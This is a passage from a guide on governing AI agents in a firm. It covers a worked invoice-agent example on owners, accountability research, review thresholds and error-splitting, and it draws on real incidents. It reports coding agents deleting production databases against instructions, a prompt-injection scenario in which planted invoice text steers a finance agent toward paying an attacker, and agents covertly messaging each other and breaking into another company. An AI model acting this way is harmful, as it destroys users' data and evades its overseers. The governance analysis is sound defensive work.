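She should sign only if she has had a real chance to refuse. If she thinks three hours a week is too little, or that IT takes too long to make changes, she should say so before she signs.

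### When the owner leaves

The deputy covers holidays and illness. If Helen Marsh leaves the firm or changes jobs within it, the agent should stop on her last day unless a successor has accepted the record. Otherwise the register will list someone who no longer works there, or responsibility for the agent will fall to whoever takes over her old job.

This rule could stop an agent that saves 33 hours of work a day, but the firm can nearly always avoid that. HR knows about most departures weeks ahead, so the leaving process can include checking the register for agents the person owns. The successor reads the record and recent error reports, practises pausing the agent, and signs. If the owner leaves without notice, the deputy can take over as owner the same day, but must explicitly accept the role and name a new deputy.

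### Agents from suppliers, shared agents and agents that start others

An agent bought from a supplier still needs an owner inside the firm. The supplier's account manager can explain how the product works but can't decide which of the wholesaler's invoices it should handle. But the owner may be unable to change the agent, or even see when the supplier changes it. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* therefore recommends both a named owner accountable for each agent's behaviour and contracts that specify what suppliers must do when an agent causes harm.

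The useful contract terms for the owner are notice before a new version, access to logs, and a contact who can investigate faults. She also needs to be able to stop the agent without the supplier's help, usually by cutting off its login to the firm's own systems. If the supplier will not accept even that, she lacks the authority the role requires and should refuse the release.

Whether several departments should share an agent depends on whether they need it to do the same job. If the wholesaler's purchasing department wants the invoice agent to compare suppliers' prices, that task needs different access and different checks. A second copy with its own login and its own owner is cleaner than one agent with two owners, and software is easy to copy. If two departments need exactly the same service, the one that runs the process should provide the owner, and the other should name a person who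 can stop that department's use of the agent.

Some agents start other agents to handle parts of a task. An owner can't sign a record for every helper that runs for thirty seconds, so the owner of the first agent should answer for all its helpers. This is reasonable only if a helper never has more access than the agent that started it, its actions appear in the log under the first agent's name, and the firm caps how many helpers can run at once. Stopping the first agent must also stop its helpers.

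Even these limits apply to each agent separately. An essay on AIhub argues that ethics frameworks for individual models cannot govern what emerges when agents connect. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, describes a real case from OpenAI in which 1,200 agents that were supposed to work individually found a way to exchange messages during a test, and 700 of them then broke into the AI company Hugging Face. If each agent had had a separate owner, those owners might not have noticed the messages. If the invoice agent regularly exchanges work with a purchasing agent, one person should also own the connection between them and be able to cut it.

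### How many agents one person can own

The answer depends mostly on how much time each agent takes. If an owner has H hours a week for agents, keeps R hours free for problems and spends h hours on each agent, the number she can own is

n = (H − R) / h.

Owning the invoice agent takes Helen Marsh about three hours a week. She spends one hour reading refused drafts and error reports, one discussing problems and changes with clerks and IT, and an average of one on the quarterly evaluation, which takes 13 hours. If she has eight hours a week for agents and keeps two free, she can own two agents like this one. A full-time owner who has 35 hours a week and keeps five free could own ten. A bank with 140 such agents would therefore need 14 full-time owners. It could easily overlook that need when every agent already has a named owner.

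An agent that sorts incoming mail might need only 15 minutes a week, so the same full-time owner could own 120 of them. But the formula assumes that problems occur one at a time. If all 120 agents use the same model and its supplier updates it, they may all need testing at once, which would take 60 hours at half an hour each. The owner would have to suspend some agents, get help or leave many of them running untested. A firm should therefore also limit how many agents under a single owner one update can affect.

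Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, puts the limit much lower. He thinks humans can oversee "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, and that beyond this neither one person nor a group could keep track of everything they do. He offers no data for this judgement, which he makes while arguing for a ban on large swarms of agents, where following every action matters more than it does for 120 mail sorters. The ten in the example above depends entirely on the assumed three hours, so it doesn't confirm his figure. Still, ten agents is a sensible point at which to ask an owner to show how they will find the time to oversee them.

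### Official guidance on ownership

Singapore issued the first government framework written specifically for AI agents. The country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced it on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans "meaningfully accountable", putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly.

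Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that the framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers agents from suppliers as well as those a firm builds itself. It divides duties among senior decision-makers, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users, which is broader than the advice to name one owner. A firm could follow both by using the framework to assign duties and making the owner responsible for ensuring they are carried out.

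Australia has more specific rules, but only for its own government agencies. Version 2.0 of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, in effect since December 2025, requires an accountable owner for each AI use case within its scope and a register of those use cases. Because owners are assigned by use rather than by software, an agency that used one agent both to answer the public and to sort grant applications could need two owners, as with the wholesaler's separate copies for finance and purchasing.

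The two documents show that the recommendation is practical enough for governments to adopt versions of it, but neither is evidence that naming an owner works.

### Whether accountability improves judgement

Psychologists have studied for decades how people behave when they expect to justify their decisions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that accountability often fails to improve judgement and sometimes makes it worse. It most reliably leads to careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that:

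- has views they don't know
- cares about accuracy
- cares about how they reached the decision more than about a particular result
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Each condition rules out a common way of holding people to account. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to shift their position towards it, and people who learn about the audience only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already done.

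Helen Marsh should become the owner before the firm buys the agent, because an owner who inherits a finished project may spend her effort defending it. Her quarterly review should be with someone who understands invoices and has not already told her that the agent must succeed. It should cover how she decided to widen the agent's scope or ignore a complaint, even in a quarter without a bad payment, because a finance director who asks only whether the firm lost money rewards luck as well as care.

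*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested how accountability affects automation bias, the tendency to miss problems that a system fails to flag or to follow its advice despite better evidence against it. In a simulated flight task, participants made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This supports telling clerks that they will have to explain their approvals, but it is weaker evidence about owners, who don't watch each decision.

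An earlier study of professional pilots, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998, is less encouraging. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference, and a signature on a record is also accountability imposed from outside. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

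Giving an owner the power to change an agent's decisions does not guarantee better decisions either. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which 292 students at the Swiss university ETH predicted how other people had done in a mathematics test. They could get estimates from a statistical model or from other people. Letting students adjust the estimates made them more willing to use the model but made the decisions less accurate. The students had no special knowledge of the people they were judging, so an experienced finance manager might do better. But the result is a good reason to give an owner evidence about the agent's errors along with the right to change its decisions.

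None of these studies tested named ownership, and no trial has compared agents that have a named owner with similar agents that don't. A large firm could run such a trial fairly easily, since it can't appoint every owner on the same day. It could randomly choose which agents get an owner first, plant the same faults in both groups, and measure how long each fault lasts.

### The owner as a scapegoat

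Naming an owner makes it easy to find someone to blame, even if that person has limited control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

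A fatal 2018 crash, which opens MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, shows how hard such cases are to judge. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety assessments, its supervision of drivers, and its failure to deal with the way people stop paying attention when a machine usually gets things right. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber. The driver had been careless, but punishing the driver did nothing about the problems at Uber.

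Accountability without control is also common in less dramatic work. *From Tool to Agent*, by Christine Lee, Min Kyung Lee and Bilge Mutlu, draws on interviews of about an hour and a half with each of 16 American workers at their workplaces. The paper calls the problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", where workers remain accountable for outcomes even though some or all of the authority has moved to the AI.

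This was clearest among the five finance workers, whose banks used automated systems to approve or deny loans. Customers who were turned down asked the workers why. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one banker said. When the system approved one of two friends in very similar situations and denied the other, another banker could only apologize. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed important circumstances in these cases, but they had few ways to add that information or change the result. The researchers call workers in this position "explainers-of-record".

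In the management interviews, a recruiting director said that choosing something other than the system's recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending." The wholesaler could easily create the same problem for its clerks, who officially make the decisions while the agent assists. If approving a draft takes one click and refusing it takes a written explanation, approval becomes the default.

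Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is. Each role also came mostly from one industry, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the role from that of working in a bank or a hospital. They interviewed only workers, who may not know what authority their managers had. But a larger project gives the finding some support. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, after several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, also found workers defending AI decisions they had not made. If these workers learned nothing from the people they explained a decision to, having to explain it often pressured them to go along with the AI.

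### One name and a whole system

SmarterArticles also reports that in September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 29 AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to shed responsibility. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought that treating agents as autonomous might be fine when the stakes are low.

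In their article on the panel, Renieris, Kiron, Mills and Kleppe recommend naming a human who is accountable for every decision. They also recommend governing the whole system, including the developers, the firm that deploys the agent and the people who decided what to use it for. The experts voted on the statement about autonomy, so the 72% does not measure support for either recommendation.

The two recommendations don't contradict each other. The owner can be the person who has to find out what went wrong and get it fixed, without being the only person at fault. The firm has to say this in its policy, because most people will otherwise read "owner" as "the one who gets fired". SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two recommendations because a name is much easier to produce than a well-governed system, and a court or newspaper will look for the name first, which is a fair warning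 about what firms will do.

A more radical answer is to stop looking for one culprit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's summary, *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* proposes "narrative responsibility", which traces the full story behind a failure and distributes ownership across teams. An investigation needs the full story, but someone still has to make sure that the fix happens. When ownership is distributed, each team can agree with the story and wait for another to act on it, which is the problem a named owner was meant to solve.

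### Deciding who answers for an error

After an error, the wholesaler can ask three questions about each person involved, including the owner:

1. **Could this person have known about the problem?** This covers what actually reached them and what their job required them to read, but nothing that became obvious only afterwards.
2. **Could this person have acted?** They need to have had a power that would have prevented or reduced the loss, and to have been free to use it.
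3. **Did this person have time?** The time between learning about the problem and the loss has to be long enough for the action, alongside their other work.

If all three answers are yes, the person is accountable for what they did or failed to do. If any answer is no, the investigator asks who created that situation, so that the test doesn't excuse everyone. For example, if a clerk had too little time, the investigator looks to whoever set the workload, and if an owner could not stop the agent, to whoever withheld that power.

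Data & Society distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Auditing reconstructs an agent's actions afterward, monitoring helps people notice serious failures while the agent is working, and steering lets them change the course of the work. An owner who has only an audit report can learn from an error but could not have prevented it.

With fast agents, the third answer will often be no. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that agents act at machine speed and that control fails when a system moves faster than its overseer can respond. When the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the production database, nobody could have stepped in between the decision and the deletion. It is more useful to ask about the weeks before, when someone could have found and removed the access token. The same is true for most agents that can do something irreversible.

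The invoice agent leaves more time because a person approves each payment. Suppose it drafts an approval that confuses two suppliers whose names both begin with "Northern". A clerk rejects the draft on 10 February and reports the error. Helen Marsh reads the report on 12 February and asks IT to make the agent compare tax numbers as well as names. IT schedules the change for 9 March because the finance director has given another project priority. Meanwhile, the agent keeps handling all suppliers. On 3 March, a second clerk approves a similar draft, and $6,200 goes to the wrong company.

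The internal auditor asks the three questions about everyone involved:

| Person | Could have known? | Could have acted? | Had time? | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second clerk | Yes, by opening the supplier's record | Yes, by refusing the draft | No. With 400 drafts in a seven-hour day, each gets about a minute. | Explaining what the screen showed |
| Helen Marsh | Yes, from 12 February | Yes, by making the agent hold invoices from suppliers with similar names | Yes, 19 days | Leaving those suppliers in scope |
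| Systems administrator | Yes, from the request | Only partly, because the finance director sets priorities | No, given those priorities | Telling the owner about the delay |
| Finance director | Yes, from the staffing plan and the project list | Yes, by adding reviewers or moving the change forward | Yes | The one-minute reviews and the delayed fix |

The clerk made the last mistake and would probably get the blame in most offices. Under the test, most of the blame falls on two managers instead. It is fair to blame Helen Marsh, because she knew about the fault, had the power to narrow the agent's work and had almost three weeks to do it. Asking IT for a permanent fix was right but did not protect the firm while it waited.

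If she had asked to hold those invoices and the finance director had refused, the director would answer for that too. If the first clerk's report had never reached her, the auditor would look at why the reporting process failed. If she had ignored the weekly reports that her record required her to read, she could not plead ignorance.

The auditor should run this review because both managers have an interest in its result. Any consequences for the owner should leave people willing to report the next error. Helen Marsh might have to explain her decision to the finance director and agree to hold affected invoices whenever a known fault is waiting for a fix. If the firm dismissed her over $6,200, the next owner would have good reason to discourage clerks from filing error reports.

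## Writing review rules that depend on the action and not on how the agent is presented

Helen Marsh owns the wholesaler's invoice agent, but she can't read 400 drafts a day, so the firm needs a rule for which drafts a person must check and how thoroughly. The rule should require framing-independent review, meaning that two actions with the same relevant facts get the same minimum review, whatever anyone calls the agent or the task.

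If F(a) is the list of relevant facts about an action a, and R(a) is the minimum review it must pass, then for any two actions a and b:

if F(a) = F(b), then R(a) = R(b).

Names, job titles and descriptions are not in F, so changing them cannot change R. R is a minimum, so a clerk who finds a draft odd can always ask for another check, but nobody may skip a check because a draft sounds reassuring. The rule governs how many checks a draft gets, but not how carefully people make them.

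### Facts that set the level, and descriptions that don't

Five kinds of fact cover most of what agents do in a firm:

| Fact | What the firm needs to know | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Money | How much the firm could lose | The amount of the payment |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo the action, and for how long | A clerk can correct a draft at any time. Money sent to a fraudster may be gone within hours. |
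| Data touched | Which records the action reads, changes or deletes | A new account number in a supplier's record redirects every later payment. |
| Effect on outsiders | Who outside the firm bears the consequences | A supplier waits for money it is owed. |
| Legal effect | Whether the action creates or ends a right or a duty | An email that accepts a higher price may bind the firm. |

*The Agentic Governance Gap* (Chatterjee, 2026) similarly advises firms to sort actions by consequence and reversibility, "not convenience", and to decide in advance which ones need human confirmation. Singapore's framework for AI agents also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, according to IMDA, the government agency that published it. Fintech News Singapore mentions payments as one of the framework's examples. This advice comes from experts and not from a trial, but it fits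 the wholesaler's problem well.

Rules based on such facts also last longer than rules about particular tools. A rule for $50,000 payments, for example, still applies next year if a different model drafts them. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) reports that Amazon's senior engineers debated how much to write about AI when the company revised its job guideline for software engineers in October 2026. They left AI out of the definition of the role, as they had left out cloud computing, because, according to Terkowitz, any account of good AI practice would look "antiquated" within a year.

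An agent's name, title, fluent tone or stated confidence should not affect the minimum review. Neither should the words "routine", "urgent" or "only a test", though each may point to a fact the firm can check. If an urgent invoice is due tomorrow, clerks can review it first, but the number of reviewers should stay the same. If a payment is routine, the supplier's payment history will show it. If a task is only a test, the agent's login should have no access to live systems.

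The firm also has to get the facts it uses to set the level of review from somewhere other than the agent. If it relies on the agent's statement that "bank details match", the same error that makes the draft dangerous also makes the review lighter. At the wholesaler, a short conventional program compares the amount of each proposed payment with the purchase order and the account number with the supplier's record, then sets the level of review. The program doesn't check whether the agent misread the invoice, so reviewers still need to open the original.

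### Where the descriptions come from

The firm supplies some of the framing when it chooses a label such as "AI employee". This framing is the easiest to deal with, because the firm can leave the label out of the program that sets the level of review.

When an agent summarises its own work, an attacker can exploit the reviewer's trust in that summary. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes "human–agent trust exploitation" among the risks of AI agents. Microsoft describes this as abusing people's trust and their deference to authority to get unsafe approvals. In one OWASP scenario, summarised by the login software company Auth0, an attacker plants instructions in a supplier's invoice. The finance agent reads them and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's bank account. A person approves it, so the records show an ordinary payment with a human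 signature.

The person who requests the work also describes it. A sales director may call an invoice urgent because a supplier is threatening to stop deliveries, and may be right, but a fraudster will use the same word. Many requesters also sincerely believe descriptions that turn out to be wrong, as happened at PocketOS.

### A routine task in a staging environment

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane wrote that the PocketOS deletion of April 2026 began with a "routine task" in the company's staging environment. Anyone who based the level of review on that description would have chosen little or none.

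In fact, the agent's command deleted a volume that held live data. Aquino reports that this volume had the same name in staging and production. The access token's description was also misleading. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

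The hosting provider, Railway, later recovered the data. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a person who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the interface for other programs, where deletion was immediate and had no undo option. A firm that had tried the website and listed "delete a volume" as reversible would have been wrong about what its agent could do, so a firm needs to check reversibility for the route its agent uses.

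Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. PocketOS had told the agent not to run destructive commands unless someone requested them. When asked why it had broken this rule, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but Crane and Railway agree on the command and on the token's access.

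Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited what its Railway token could do. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. Either way, a review rule has to be enforced by software that the agent cannot bypass. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a message to someone's phone.

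Railway chose a delay instead and now holds every deletion for 48 hours. The level of review depends partly on whether someone can undo the action, so a delayed deletion needs less checking beforehand, as long as somebody will notice it within the 48 hours.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported a case similar to PocketOS in July 2026, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data. The label "only a test" can also mislead when the work really is a test. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) describes internal evaluations at OpenAI in which agents affected other organisations' systems.

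### Review levels for the invoice agent

At present, the wholesaler's clerks open all 400 drafts and spend about a minute on each, whether the invoice is for $80 or $80,000. The firm could replace this with three levels:

| Which invoices | Number a day | Minimum review | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $2,000, with an amount that matches the purchase order and bank details already on file | 320 | A full review of a random 10% before payment | 32 |
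| All other invoices below $25,000 with bank details already on file | 70 | One full review | 70 |
| $25,000 or more, or any amount with new bank details | 10 | Two full reviews by different people, plus a phone call to a number on file if the bank details are new | 20 |
| **Total** | **400** | | **122** |

In a full review, the clerk opens the original invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record. New bank details need two reviewers even on a small invoice, because later payments will go to the same account.

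A person still approves every payment, as the firm's policy requires. For the small invoices, though, that person approves the day's list as a whole once clerks have checked the 32 in the sample, and nobody opens the other 288. If 2% of those are faulty, about six bad drafts go through every day, and the finance director should accept that in writing.

The firm can calculate roughly where to put the lower threshold. A review is worth doing if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost, which is the comparison behind the Learned Hand formula. If c is the cost of a review, p the share of drafts that are faulty, r the share of errors a reviewer finds and s the share of the invoice amount that an average error costs, then the break-even amount is

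A = c / (p × r × s).

Suppose a review costs $4 in staff time, 2% of drafts are faulty, reviewers find 41% of errors, and the average error costs a quarter of the invoice, since suppliers return many duplicate payments. Then the threshold is A = 4 / (0.02 × 0.41 × 0.25), or about $1,950. If the agent's error rate fell to 1%, the threshold would rise to about $3,900. If reviewers instead found 82% of errors, it would fall to about $980. The uncertain inputs are r and s, so a firm should treat the answer as a starting point.

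Based on the calculation alone, the firm would review no drafts below the threshold. It reviews a 10% sample so that it notices if the agent gets worse. The program should draw the sample at random after the agent has finished its drafts, so that neither the agent nor a clerk can influence which drafts a person opens.

#### Payments split to stay under a threshold

Any threshold gives someone a reason to stay below it. A $30,000 invoice needs two reviewers, but if it were split into 16 invoices for $1,875, each would have only a 10% chance of being reviewed, and there is a 19% chance (0.9 to the power of 16) that no one would review any of them.

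The wholesaler's program therefore adds up all invoices on the same purchase order, and all those from the same supplier on the same day, and uses the total to set the review level for each invoice. The firm doesn't need to prove that anyone meant to avoid a review. A supplier may have a good reason to bill each delivery separately, and an agent told to clear invoices quickly might split one without being asked.

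Someone could still spread payments over several days and purchase orders. A longer period would catch more of this, but would also move many honest suppliers with frequent small invoices to a higher level. Instead, the internal auditor can check each supplier's monthly total and investigate sudden increases.

The same idea applies to actions that don't involve money. If deleting 1,000 customer records needs two reviewers, an agent should not be able to delete them one at a time without review.

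#### One invoice under three descriptions

Suppose an existing supplier's invoice for $18,400 matches its purchase order but carries a new bank account number. The clerk might see any of these descriptions:

| Source | Description | Minimum review |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's label | "Prepared by Kevin, accounts payable associate" | Two reviewers and a phone call |
| The agent's summary | "Routine monthly invoice. Bank details verified. Confidence 98%." | Two reviewers and a phone call |
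| A sales director's request | "Urgent, they stop deliveries tonight. Just a formality." | Two reviewers and a phone call |

The program never reads the descriptions. It finds that the account number differs from the one on file and sends the draft to two people. If deliveries will really stop tonight, the reviewers should check this invoice before the others. The agent's claim to have verified the bank details is false, so the clerk should file an error report even if the supplier confirms the new account.

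### What Amazon changed after its outages

Amazon tightened its approval rules twice after failures that involved AI tools. The company and the press disagree about the role AI played, but the dispute is useful because the reported versions of the rules apply under different conditions.

In December 2025, a fault interrupted a cost-tracking service in one region of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. If that is right, describing an agent as a tool contributed to less review, the opposite of what the advice on tool framing implies.

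Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". That requirement depends on which system someone can change, and it makes sense whether or not Amazon is right about the cause.

More outages followed on the retail website in March 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) also reported this plan. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Such a rule would depend on where the code came from and who submitted it.

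Internal documents obtained by Business Insider describe a different rule. According to NDTV's summary of them, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change to these systems in an approval tool and get two people to review it. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, because the requirement applied to important systems and not to AI-assisted work as such.

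AI was probably still part of the motive. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of a meeting document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that someone deleted the line before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

The March outages suggest why it is better to base a rule on the system affected. On 2 March, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in a disruption partly triggered by its AI assistant Q. On 5 March, it lost 6.3 million orders in an outage after someone deployed a change without formal approval. Amazon says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

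By Amazon's account, a rule for AI-assisted changes would not have covered the much larger outage. It might not have covered the smaller one either, since it's unclear whether a change is AI-assisted when an engineer asks an AI for advice and then makes the change by hand. A rule for Tier-1 systems would cover both outages. But the 5 March change was made without going through an existing approval process, so requiring a second reviewer helps only if the software blocks changes that don't have one.

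### Relaxing a rule as the agent improves

Fixed rules can waste effort. If the invoice agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, clerks who still check 32 small invoices a day will find almost no errors, and they may stop looking carefully. The firm should then change the rule through a dated decision based on measured errors. Otherwise the rule will change informally, as clerks get used to the agent and start approving drafts unread.

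For the wholesaler, the procedure could be:

1. Helen Marsh proposes the change and states which invoices it covers.
2. The internal auditor checks the error figures. They must come from the current version of the agent and from the same type of invoice.
3. The finance director approves or refuses in writing. Helen Marsh does not decide alone.
4. The decision has a start date, an end date no more than six months later and an error rate at which the old rule returns.
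5. If nobody renews the decision, the old rule returns on the end date.

Tightening a rule should be much quicker. Helen Marsh can require more review the same day and explain it afterwards.

The evidence needs to be strong enough to rule out luck. Suppose the firm will halve the sample to 5% if it is reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of small drafts are faulty. In 20 working days, clerks review 640 small drafts. If the true error rate were 1%, the sample would contain about six faulty drafts, and the chance of two or fewer would be just under 5%. So the firm can relax the rule if the sample contains no more than two faulty drafts.

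That test works only if someone finds nearly every error in the sample. If clerks catch 41% of errors and find two, the sample probably contains about five, and the agent fails. The auditor should recheck the 640 drafts before the decision, or at least correct the count for the errors clerks miss.

Good results on small invoices don't justify relaxing the checks on new bank details. If one in 1,000 invoices with a new account number is fraudulent, a run of 200 such invoices has an 82% chance of containing no fraud. A clean record over several months would therefore be almost no help in judging whether the phone calls are still necessary.

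When the underlying model is updated, the agent needs a new trial, and sampling should then go back to 10%. If updates arrive every month, the firm may never collect enough results to relax its reviews. The old invoices used in the trial can't fully replace live results, because they won't include new layouts or new kinds of fraud.

### Whether fixed rules can keep up with agents

*Delegation Without Living Governance* raises the more fundamental objection that rules written in advance cannot govern agents at all. It observes that most governance assumes people can write rules beforehand, then check compliance and assign blame afterwards. This worked while institutions could keep pace with what they supervised. But agents make thousands of small decisions in sequences that no committee could reconstruct, so a manager who approves the goal may have little influence over what happens next.

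The paper supports this with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Norbert Wiener showed that feedback works only if it arrives in time. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as the system has ways to go wrong. The paper extends this law to speed, which Ashby's original did not cover. It also cites safety research to argue that complex systems usually fail through gradual drift rather than one bad decision.

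The paper's proposed solution is a "Governance Twin", a separate system that runs alongside the agent, watches for drift and lets people intervene while the agent is working. The paper gives no results from using one.

The argument about speed applies only to reviews that happen after an action, or to a person who watches and tries to step in, not to an action that can't take effect until someone approves it. The wholesaler's agent can draft 400 approvals in a minute, but the money stays in the bank until a clerk has finished reviewing them. The firm only has to know what a payment to a new account could cost, not predict what the agent will decide.

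Fixed limits may be most useful where agents act fastest. At PocketOS, a monitoring system that alerted Crane immediately would have given him at most nine seconds to respond. A fixed 48-hour delay on every deletion would have given him two days.

Drift is a better objection, because a firm can check every action separately and miss the combined effect. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, a World Economic Forum article, Sharma imagines a purchasing agent that negotiates slightly better terms in one deal after another until an important supplier collapses. Each deal might pass review. The invoice agent could drift similarly by gradually accepting larger delivery charges on small invoices.

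To notice this, the wholesaler needs to watch totals and trends as well as individual drafts. The existing sample can provide a simple trigger for wider review. In a normal week, clerks review 160 small invoices, of which about three should be faulty, and find one or two of the faulty ones. By chance alone, they would find five or more in a week less than once a year. If they find that many, they fully review every small invoice until someone has explained the increase. The firm can set a similar trigger for average delivery charges, which a slow drift would change long before it caused many obvious errors.

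So the objection justifies adding monitoring, but not dropping fixed minimums. The paper calls static rules "necessary but insufficient" and treats compliance as a minimum. Sharma also warns that static audits can't keep up, yet recommends fixed points at which high-stakes actions wait for human approval. IMDA adds regular audits of whether human oversight is still effective, and a firm needs these audits under either approach.

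### When it matters that an AI did the work

People and AI systems make different mistakes. A tired clerk might mistype one account number. If the agent misreads a supplier's new layout, it may make the same mistake on every invoice from that supplier, and each draft will be neatly written. A firm that ignores who did the work therefore seems to be ignoring something relevant.

An agent's error rate is relevant if the firm has measured it. Suppose version 4 of the invoice agent misses 3% of duplicates, while clerks who draft approvals by hand miss 1%. That difference would be the same if the firm gave the agent a human name or called it a spreadsheet. The firm can include it in F and require more review of possible duplicates from version 4. The label "AI-generated" is a poor substitute for a measured error rate because it applies to good and bad agents alike.

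Firms often lack data on whether incidents are more common with AI tools. After the December incident, Amazon told The Register that it had "not seen compelling evidence" that they are, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. The Register noted that Amazon had provided no data others could use to check this. Without data, a claim that AI work is just as safe deserves no more weight than a claim that it is more dangerous.

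A new agent's lack of a track record justifies the full checks during its trial period. A new payroll program or a temporary clerk whose accuracy nobody has measured should get the same checks.

The kind of error can also change how people review. Random sampling is bad at finding isolated mistakes, since a single faulty invoice has only a 10% chance of being in the sample. But if one fault affects 20 of the day's 320 small invoices, the sample has an almost 90% chance of including at least one of them. A clerk who finds one should correct the draft, then search for others from the same supplier or with the same layout.

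The same rule should cover payments that people prepare by hand. An $18,400 payment to a new bank account needs two reviewers and a phone call even if a clerk enters it without using the agent. Otherwise, anyone could avoid the checks by entering the payment by hand.

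## Staffing and testing the reviews

The review levels determine which invoices a clerk has to open, but a clerk can spend four minutes on an invoice and still approve a faulty draft. A required review is useful only if it stops errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control.

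Accountants have long dealt with this problem. Companies rely on managers' reviews, such as a monthly comparison of budgeted and actual spending, to catch accounting mistakes. *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012), a report by the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, lists insufficient testing of these reviews' effectiveness among the auditors' most common failings. Firms that use agents depend on human review just as heavily. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

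### An experiment with hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people check an agent's work when nothing signals a problem. Their 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an obvious defect that failed the study's automatic checks, and one with a silent defect that passed them. The researchers told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

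Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes. Success also rose with programming skill, from 17% of silent defects among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not predict success, which suggests that a firm should choose reviewers for their knowledge of invoices rather than of AI.

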